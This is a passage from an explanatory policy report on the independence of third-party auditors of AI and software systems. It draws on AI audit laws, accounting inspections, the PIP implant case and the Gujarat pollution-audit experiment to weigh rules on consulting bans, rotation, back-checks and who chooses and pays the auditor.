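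The auditor must not have sold the company, or any legal entity connected with it, non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit begins. It must also promise not to sell them such services for 12 months after the audit ends. Because the audits are annual, these periods leave no gap, so an auditor can't sell a client related services for as long as it keeps auditing that client. These rules still allow the auditor to sell unrelated services, whereas ForHumanity forbids that too.

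The Act bars an auditor from auditing the same company for more than ten consecutive years. This limit does little to change a new auditor's incentives. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $40,000 a year from a client and has a 50% chance of losing all its remaining years with that client if it reports honestly. If a false pass carries an expected loss of $120,000, as in the earlier example with a 6% chance of exposure, lying pays whenever more than six years remain. The auditor would be tempted to lie in its first three years, but from the fifth onwards it would expect to lose money by lying. A seven-year limit would remove the temptation, since no more than six years would ever remain. But a shorter limit would also force clients to replace auditors just as those auditors had come to know a complicated system.

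Article 37 also forbids fees that depend on the result of the audit, as do SB 813 and ForHumanity's code. These bans stop the most direct way to pay for a pass. They don't remove the auditor's incentive to pass a client in the hope of being hired again, because rehiring can depend on the result even if the contract doesn't say so.

### Advice from 11 months ago

The table compares how these regimes treat one hypothetical case. Eleven months ago, an audit firm finished designing a developer's procedure for assessing the risk of bias. The developer still uses the procedure and wants the same firm to audit it. The table assumes that each regime applies to the developer and that the auditor isn't an accounting firm.

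| Regime | May the firm do the audit now? | Would it help to wait two more months? |
|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity's licence | No, because 12 months have not passed | Yes, under the 12-month rule |
| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification | No; a certification body may not sell this advice to anyone | No |
| AB 1405 | No, because the firm would evaluate its own work | No |
| SB 813 | It depends on the criteria due by May 2027, but AB 1405 bars a covered audit | The same |
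| EU AI Act (notified bodies) | No; the ban on conflicting activities covers consultancy | No |
| Digital Services Act | No, because 12 months have not passed | Probably |
| White House Accord | No binding rule | No binding rule |

A firm that worked for a company 11 months ago is almost always barred from auditing it, but the rules differ at 13 months. Under ForHumanity's rules and the Digital Services Act, eligibility depends mainly on how much time has passed, although the Act's general ban on conflicts of interest might still apply. Under AB 1405, it depends on what work the firm did, which is a better test than a date for preventing firms from auditing their own work.

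But a firm could also more easily dispute whether AB 1405 applies to it. If the firm had only commented on a draft written by the developer's staff, it could claim that it hadn't "materially designed" anything. The Digital Services Act would still bar it for 12 months, because commenting on the draft was a non-audit service related to the matter under audit. The two kinds of rule would work best together.

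If the firm were a licensed accounting practice, the accounting profession's own standards would govern the question under AB 1405. And if the firm had advised the developer only on pensions, the ban on self-review wouldn't apply, so the firm would have to decide for itself whether the relationship was likely to impair its independence, at least until someone complained.

### What the law leaves to the firm

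A law, unlike a private licence, binds auditors that never agreed to it. It can create a public register and give an official the power to investigate. It can also make the audit compulsory, as Illinois and the Digital Services Act do.

AB 1405 still leaves much of the content to private bodies. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and the law names ISO, the US standards institute NIST and the accounting profession as possible sources. ForHumanity isn't named, but the list isn't exhaustive. If two recognised standards fit a system and one is easier to meet, the law doesn't require the auditor to use the harder one. Merrow could look for an auditor whose published procedure already uses the easier one.

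The audited firm normally chooses and pays its auditor. AB 1405 provides that reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest. SB 813 allows payment at market rates, the EU AI Act lets the developer choose its notified body, and the Digital Services Act makes the platform pay for the audit. These laws mostly reduce V by barring other business between the auditor and the firm, or raise L by threatening auditors with exclusion, but they do little to reduce q, the chance that an honest auditor loses the client.

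Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark alongside one of the November recommendations, that California consider having state officials assign auditors to AI companies.

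Assigning auditors to developers would reduce q directly. If an official chose the auditor and the developer couldn't dismiss it, the auditor would no longer lose the contract for honestly reporting that the developer had failed, even if the developer still paid the bill. The auditor would then have to keep the official happy, so the audit's rigor would depend heavily on whether the official wanted strict audits or ones that caused no trouble. The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, to fund a public computing service. As long as companies still choose and negotiate with their auditors, a surcharge would give them another reason to buy the smallest audit the law allows.

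## Who catches a licensed auditor that breaks the rules?

Suppose Merrow's auditor certified the CV-scoring software even though the software had failed a criterion. Everyone who knows about the failure works for Merrow or the auditor, and both firms gain by keeping quiet. Nobody can punish the auditor until an outsider discovers the false certification or an insider reports it.

| Means of detection | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
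|---|---|---|
| Inspection of working papers | A missing document, a skipped test, a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | Evidence that somebody invented |
| Witnessed audit | An auditor who asks too little or doesn't understand the software | Favours in audits that nobody watches |
| Peer review, in which another audit firm examines the auditor's work | Poor methods and weak supervision | Bad habits that the whole trade shares |
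| Back-check | A false result, even if the file looks perfect | Harm that the criteria don't cover |
| Complaint | Harm that a customer or user has noticed | Harm that the victim can't see, such as an unfair score |
| Whistleblower | A secret understanding or invented evidence | Anything that insiders don't recognise as wrong |
| Lawsuit | Emails and contracts that a court orders the firms to hand over | Harm too small or uncertain to sue over |

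A back-check, like those researchers used on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, is the best routine test of a suspiciously tidy file because it doesn't rely on what the auditor wrote down. The other methods work better together. For example, an inspector who opened two of an auditor's 100 files at random would have only a 2% chance of seeing Merrow's, but a tip from a former employee would raise that to almost 100%.

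### Enron paid its auditor twice

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*. ForHumanity argues that Andersen could hardly reject accounts it had helped to construct. The consulting ban in ForHumanity's licence would have removed slightly more than half of this income, but Andersen would still have risked losing $25 million a year by refusing to approve the accounts.

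ForHumanity credits investors and analysts with exposing the fraud at Enron, which had to publish figures they could question. ForHumanity's rules don't require Merrow to publish its bias tests, so an analyst who doubted its certificate would have little evidence to check.

ForHumanity also treats Enron as an extreme exception to the "99.99% of regular audits". But an audit can be bad without causing a scandal. The PCAOB, which Congress created after Enron, found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The PCAOB deliberately picks risky audits to inspect, and many of those companies' accounts may have been correct anyway. Even so, the absence of scandal is weak evidence that auditors are doing their job.

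### A certificate for industrial silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades before investigators found that it was passing off cheap industrial silicone as a medical product. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met safety rules. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland maintained its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

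French courts have disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013, a court ruled that it was and ordered it to pay millions of euros. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, so hundreds of women had to pay back their damages. In October 2018, France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, threw out the 2015 ruling. According to Reuters, the court said TÜV had been obliged to check the implants. TÜV said that PIP's fraud was "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018).

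In February 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV, the certifier, could have detected the defect in PIP's breast implants. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. The court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, or at least €39 million for more than 13,000 women. The latest rulings, from 31 January and 5 June 2024, also went against TÜV. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the Cour de cassation held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections in response to suspicious facts, that might have revealed the defect.

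The comparison that the Aix court described would have cost very little and would not have required cutting open an implant. An auditor could do something similar at Merrow. Suppose Merrow's log shows a bias test every month, so an inspector who read only the log would find nothing missing. If the company's computing bills show only two test runs all year, the auditor should ask what happened to the other ten.

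The case also bears on whom an auditor is liable to, a question Carrier left open. The women had no contract with TÜV, yet French courts let them claim damages from it. A rejected job applicant would find it harder to do the same, because a low score is much weaker evidence of harm than an implant filled with the wrong silicone.

Lawsuits are also slow. Eleven years passed between the first ruling and the latest. If an auditor discounts future losses by 10% a year, a $2 million penalty due in eleven years is equivalent to a penalty of about $700,000 today. For Merrow's auditor, lying would then become unprofitable only when the chance of exposure reached about 14%, instead of 5%.

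### Vendors that bring their own auditors

Many software companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. Other firms sell software that helps companies prepare for the report and gather evidence, and some of them also introduce clients to auditors. Such a vendor is in a similar position to Merrow's pre-audit consultant, but it may have hundreds of clients to steer toward particular auditors.

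In April 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explained how these arrangements can threaten an auditor's independence under the American accounting profession's code. One threat arises when an auditor gets a large share of its introductions from one vendor, even if neither pays the other. This covers an auditor that only receives referrals, a case that ForHumanity's ban on guiding clients "to each other" leaves unclear. The guidance doesn't set a maximum share.

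Some vendors' contracts give them more direct control. A vendor may sell the audit as part of a package and keep the right to change the auditor's fee, so it could punish a strict auditor without sending clients to another one. It may also set a fixed deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. A clause against "disparaging" the vendor could prevent the auditor from telling the client that the vendor's software doesn't work. Under the guidance, an auditor should refuse the work if it can't reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level. But the auditor makes that judgement itself, and it may depend on the vendor for most of its clients.

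A month earlier, anonymous posts on Substack had accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of generating fake reports. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the writer was a former client who also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign certifiers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* also reports an allegation that Delve produced identical audit reports for different clients. Delve denies the accusations. Its founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, and the company attributed similarities between reports to standard templates.

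Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and several of Delve's clients said they were moving to competitors. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. The AICPA could discipline its own members and refer unlicensed auditors to state authorities. These responses don't establish that the allegations are true.

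Delve's explanation about templates is a reasonable objection to treating similar wording as proof of fraud. Comparing the findings would be more informative. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that customers should be curious if dozens of organisations all report no incidents. If an honest audit has a 10% chance of finding at least one exception, the chance that 50 independent audits would all find none is about 0.5%. A scheme owner that collected every report could run this check for almost nothing, but a customer who sees only one report can't.

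### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects an audit firm every year if the firm audits at least 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that inspectors choose most audits for their risk and some at random. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms. They check whether the auditor had enough suitable evidence for its opinion, and the most serious failures appear in Part I.A of the public report.

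The firm sees a draft of the inspection report first and has 30 days to challenge it (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, 2026). The PCAOB's board can change the findings, and the firm can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review them. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. If it doesn't, the PCAOB publishes them, as it did with one firm in March 2026 in an "expanded report" (PCAOB, 2026). Unlike a fine, this penalty doesn't apply if the firm improves in time.

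The table shows the percentage of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, from Ho and Flook's figures.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post on CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. Its author puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. He also notes that the PCAOB dated the four reports weeks apart, although the previous year's all had the same date. He suspects that some firms persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings, but concedes that this is speculation. His calculation also doesn't rule out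 the possibility that the inspectors chose a different mix of audits.

The rates had already fallen at all six firms in 2024, before most of the current board arrived, so leniency by the new board can't explain the whole trend. But the trend doesn't prove that inspection made the audits better, because a deficiency rate also falls if inspectors choose easier audits or the board deletes findings. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that the results may not be comparable from year to year.

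Other results are less encouraging. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes an international survey of regulators, which found that the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. To separate the effect of inspection from changes in the inspectors, researchers would need to compare similar inspected and uninspected auditors on a measure that inspectors don't control, such as how often companies later correct their accounts. Erinc's finding that companies favour auditors with better inspection results suggests one way inspection could help, because auditors may lose clients after a bad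 report.

In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair left that July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. In January 2026, the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4% and replaced most of its board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). There is no public evidence that he influenced EY's result, but outsiders can't check because the law keeps the exchanges over draft reports secret.

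The new board plans to focus on firms' overall quality-control systems instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Inspecting those systems could reveal that a partner's bonus depends on a single client, which an inspector might not learn from one audit file. But if inspectors open fewer files, they are less likely to find any particular false pass. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems.

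In November 2026, the PCAOB approved a strategy that directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That may be a sensible way to protect investors on a smaller budget. But if an audit scheme for hiring software copied this strategy, it would overlook most of the people it was supposed to protect, because rejected applicants can rarely show what the rejection cost them.

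### What can an auditor lose?

An auditor that loses its licence or accreditation can no longer sell a certain kind of certificate, but this doesn't compensate anyone harmed by a false one. Fines don't either, unless the law passes the money on to the victims. Bans on individuals can apply to the partner who gained most from a false pass, even if the firm has closed.

Delay also weakens these penalties. The PCAOB must keep its enforcement cases confidential until it settles or decides them. The SEC's chief accountant has said that firms therefore try to "slow roll" cases so that the public hears of them years later, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). ForHumanity's ethics committee investigates in confidence too, so an accused auditor would have the same reason to stall and could keep finding clients during the investigation.

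In 2026, the SEC set up its own group to pursue auditors. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that the group will look for a "fundamental failure", such as an audit without the required second reviewer, and isn't expected to second-guess auditors' judgements. It therefore probably wouldn't pursue an auditor who was slightly too generous about ten pieces of borderline evidence.

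People who relied on a false report may be able to sue. In December 2025, a federal judge in Delaware allowed investors to proceed with a claim that BDO had given a false clean opinion on a company's accounts, according to King & Spalding. The court had not yet decided whether the opinion was false. A supermarket that bought Merrow's software because of its certificate might try a similar claim. A rejected applicant who never saw the certificate couldn't say she had relied on it. She would need an argument more like the one against TÜV, that the certifier had failed to do its job.

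The heaviest loss may come from clients leaving. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff.

### Can a small scheme owner afford to punish anyone?

The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The PCAOB publishes more than 150 inspection reports a year, so this is up to $2.4 million per report. That figure overstates the cost of an inspection, because the budget also pays for writing standards and disciplining auditors, and a multinational's accounts take much longer to check than Merrow's software. But ForHumanity listed only eight licensees in November 2025, and it doesn't appear to publish how much they pay.

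Suppose eight licensees each do five audits a year at $50,000 and pay the scheme owner 10% of their fees. The owner receives $200,000 a year. If it costs $10,000 to review a file and the reviewer recognises 30% of false passes, the owner must review seven files a year to give each false pass a 5% chance of being caught. That costs $70,000, or 35% of the owner's income, which must also cover updating the criteria and investigating complaints.

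The 5% figure assumes that exposure would cost the auditor $2 million. An auditor that could keep working under other criteria might lose only $400,000. Lying would then be profitable unless the chance of exposure was at least 25%. To reach that chance, the owner would have to review 34 of the 40 files, which would cost $340,000 that it doesn't have. Volunteers could do some of the work more cheaply, but those with the right skills may work for competing auditors, and clients might object to showing them confidential files.

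An owner that finds a false pass then has to decide whether to revoke the licence and lose that licensee's fees, or keep quiet and risk a scandal. If a scandal would destroy the whole scheme and revocation would cost the owner nothing but those fees, an owner that cared only about income would revoke the licence only if the chance of a scandal was greater than the licensee's share of its income. With 50 equal licensees, the chance would have to be above 2%. With eight, it would have to be above 12.5%, and if one licensee brought in 40% of the income, above 40%. The licensee can do the same calculation, so the threat of revocation is weakest against the auditor that issues the most certificates.

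Revoking an auditor's license can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. If the auditor had certified 20 other firms honestly, those firms' customers would doubt their certificates too, which would give the owner another reason to settle for a warning.

ForHumanity is a charity with a public mission, so it may be more willing to give up income than this calculation assumes, especially if donations cover most of its costs. But it would be safer not to rely on that. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokerage firms, so it doesn't lose that income when it punishes an auditor, although the SEC still controls its budget. A private owner can't impose such a fee on companies in general, but it could charge each audited firm directly at the start of an audit, whether the firm passes or fails. If the owner then revoked an auditor's licence, it would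 keep the income from every client that moved to another licensed auditor, provided one had time to take them on.

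## Do auditors report more truthfully when the audited firm does not choose or pay them?

A scheme owner that collected the audit fee from each firm could also choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a similar arrangement with the auditors of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly chose which factories would come under new rules, so the rules are the most likely explanation for later differences between those factories and the others.

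### Strict rules, cheap reports

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor makes three visits of about a day each, measures the pollution in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

Under Gujarat's old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict. Every audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. Gujarat therefore already had versions of accreditation, rotation and licence withdrawal.

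Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. During the experiment, plants that followed the old rules and reported paying for an audit paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business to focus on consulting. These auditors said they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

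### What the researchers changed

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. The 240 plants in the control group carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
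- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the percentage, but the visits were unannounced and usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

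To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of that pollutant's back-check readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some control plants, so the researchers could compare the colleges' readings with the auditors' under both sets of rules. The difference was very clear for suspended particles, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

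| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Honest audits could also produce a cluster like this if plants cleaned up just enough to comply, but then the back-checks would have clustered there too. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one slightly below the limit, because it attracts less attention than a very clean result.

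Across all the pollutants, control-group auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%, and reduced the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. The table shows the false reporting that remained.

The result doesn't seem to be due to more honest auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit when the plant hadn't chosen the firm. The same test on the size of the understatement was less conclusive because there were few back-checks to compare.

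Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in wastewater and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

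Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also doubled government inspections at half of the plants, from about two a year to four. In preliminary results, the extra inspections led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution.

### Which change made auditors more honest?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group to measure the effects well.

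Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work alone. If someone else assigned Merrow's auditor, for example, the auditor would no longer lose a client by honestly failing Merrow, so q would be zero. But Merrow could still offer a bribe, and at a 6% chance of exposure it could easily afford one. Back-checks would have to raise that chance above 15% before the auditor's expected loss exceeded the $300,000 that Merrow would lose by failing the audit.

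If auditors were back-checked but plants still chose them, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. If auditors' fees rose but they were neither back-checked nor assigned to plants, they could keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the client, and report as before.

There is some weaker evidence on the separate effects of the four changes. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling until then. The researchers introduced this pay for the whole treatment group at once, so something else that changed then could have contributed. But these auditors had reported more pollution than the control group from the start, so the other three changes seem to have had an effect even without pay for accuracy.

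Back-checks may also have improved reporting on their own. Once the surprise visits to control plants began, auditors reported more accurately at those plants if one of their clients had recently been checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

### When the borrower pays for the grade

Bond ratings are a better test of the effect of payment alone. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and a better grade usually means a lower interest rate. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers.

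Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, Moody's ratings were higher. Afterwards, S&P's rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. The published version, by Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) under the same title, adds that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. One would expect a conflict of interest to matter most for these bonds, because the agency had more to gain or the issuer had more need of a higher rating.

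The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not that it became less accurate, because it might have been too strict before 1974. Checking that would require comparing the ratings with later defaults.

In a self-published paper, *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business from issuers who shop around, but denies that removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings accurate. He suggests that revenue from investors might help. Removing the incentive would plausibly not be enough for auditors either. An auditor with a guaranteed fee has no need to please Merrow, but also has no financial reason to spend another week testing the software. Gujarat's pay for accuracy was meant to give auditors such a reason.

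### Garages that do more than test

The consulting ban is based on the assumption that an auditor with other services to sell will be more lenient. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Toffel, 2017) describes the same incentive among private inspectors in general. But selling other services could also make an inspector stricter. A garage that both tests and repairs cars may profit from failing a car, because the driver then needs a repair. A garage with a large business besides testing may also be stricter because it has more to lose from a scandal.

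*The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring* (Pierce and Toffel, 2013) examined this using millions of vehicle emissions tests in a US state that leaves testing to private businesses. It found that what else a business sold and how it was governed affected how strictly it tested. Certain combinations of services made leniency less of a problem. Pierce and Toffel expected governance to matter partly through standard procedures and internal monitoring.

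This is at best mixed support for a total ban on other services. It suggests that ForHumanity should ask whether a particular service gives the auditor a reason to pass the client. Tax advice to Merrow probably would, because Merrow could take that business elsewhere after a bad audit. An auditor that sells repairs for the faults it finds might be tempted to fail Merrow this year and pass its own repairs the next, so the ban on self-review would still be needed, whatever the effect on strictness.

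Vehicle emissions testing also shows that a numerical limit doesn't prevent manipulation. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that the number of results dropped abruptly at the legal threshold, much as in Gujarat. When the state tightened its limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### The auditor who comes back

Large retailers and clothing brands often have auditors check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. The audits covered nearly 6,000 suppliers (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021, a summary under the same title). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training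 or experience, and when all its members were men.

Nobody assigned these auditors at random, and factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways from those whose buyers paid. A lower count on a return visit could also mean that the factory had fixed problems. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a related paper by the same three researchers, interprets the result as laxity among auditors with continuing relationships. If that is right, it supports changing the people on the audit team, as Accredia recommends after three audits.

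It is weaker evidence for changing the audit firm. Gujarat limited audit firms to three years with a plant, but false reporting was still widespread, perhaps because the replacement firm also depended on the plant for its fee. Rotation also means that a new auditor has to learn how the client works, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields may need assignments longer than a year.

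In the factory study, more experienced teams reported more violations but returning auditors reported fewer, which suggests that general experience and familiarity with one client have different effects. Merrow's audit firm could keep the benefit of experience by sending a different senior auditor who had tested other companies' hiring software. The new auditor could read the old file and still notice things that the previous one had come to accept.

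### Which rules have been tested?

None of these studies involved AI auditors, so all the evidence comes from other industries and may not apply to AI audits. In the table, "direct" means researchers studied that kind of rule in another audit or rating market.

| Rule | Most relevant finding | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the auditor | False compliance readings fell by about 80% in Gujarat | Direct, but only as part of a package |
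| Someone repeats part of the audit | The same result, plus more accurate reports after surprise visits | Direct as part of the package; tentative alone |
| Someone other than the audited firm pays | S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay; factory auditors found less when suppliers paid | Direct |
| Rotation | Returning factory auditors reported fewer violations | Direct for people, weak for audit firms |
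| Consulting ban | Other services affected how strictly garages tested cars | Mixed |
| Limit on referrals | No test of referrals themselves | Analogy |

Auditors seem to be more lenient when more money is at stake. S&P's behaviour towards issuers with high expected fees fits this. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by issuers probably had more business to lose. By analogy, a consultant that refers 17 clients to an auditor may well have more influence than any one of those clients, because it controls more business. But nobody has shown how many referrals it takes to change an auditor's findings.

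### Auditing without a meter

In Gujarat, a second person could return to the same pipe and take another sample. Parts of Merrow's audit can be repeated too. If Merrow keeps the tested version of the software and the test data, a second auditor can rerun the bias calculation and should get nearly the same number. If Merrow has updated the software since the audit, the two results could differ even though both auditors were honest. For back-checks to be useful, a scheme should therefore require firms to preserve the audited version.

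No meter reading can settle whether Merrow's risk assessment is good enough, so if a second auditor disagrees with the first, either could be right. The scheme owner could still look for bias by having second auditors judge many of the same files without seeing the first result. Suppose they disagreed with one auditor on 20 criteria, and the original auditor had been more generous on 16 of them. If honest disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this favourable to clients would occur only about 0.6% of the time. This wouldn't prove any particular finding false, but it would be a good reason to look more closely at the auditor.

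Gujarat's package may also work less well on sincere bias. An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows how to be more accurate, but one who honestly overrates Merrow's risk assessment does not. Assignment may still help, because an auditor whom Merrow hadn't hired might feel less need to take its side. Moore and colleagues' auditors were more lenient when they merely imagined that the company had hired them.

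Back-checks on AI could also be expensive. For the small scheme in the earlier example, with 40 audits a year and an income of $200,000, repeating eight audits in full at $50,000 each would cost $400,000. Repeating a tenth of the work in each would cost only $40,000, but if the owner picked criteria at random and a false pass depended on a single criterion, the chance of rechecking that criterion would be 2%. The owner would do better to concentrate on tests that firms often fail and that a second auditor can reproduce cheaply.

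Auditors also need to see what the firm actually runs or sells. Plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on those days. Merrow could likewise show its auditor a more careful version of the software than the one it sells. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other industries gave auditors some way to get confidential information, whereas outside reviewers of AI have often struggled to get access.

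Finally, assigning auditors works only if firms are compelled to some degree to take part. The law required Gujarat's plants to have an audit, yet about 30% submitted no report in a typical year of the experiment. If ForHumanity assigned Merrow an auditor it didn't like, Merrow could switch to another scheme.

### Public, appointed or chosen by the firm

Stein and colleagues distinguish between auditors that the developer selects or pays, private auditors that a public body appoints, and public bodies that do the auditing themselves. Academics and civil society groups can also examine AI independently. The table shows the main trade-offs for the first three. Some of the drawbacks are inferred from Gujarat and the California proposals.

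| Who audits? | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A private auditor chosen by the firm | Existing skills and staff; can expand quickly | The auditor has a reason to please the firm |
| A private auditor appointed by a public body | Private skills, with less dependence on the firm | Somebody has to run the pool, set fees and match auditors to systems |
| A public body | The most independence from the firm; better suited to sensitive information | It must hire and keep scarce experts, and may be slower and less flexible |

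Public bodies and private auditors can handle different parts of the same audit. Stein and colleagues divide the work into designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. In US aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices, while public bodies assess only the auditors. Public involvement tends to be greater when information is sensitive, claims are expensive to verify and the risks are poorly understood.

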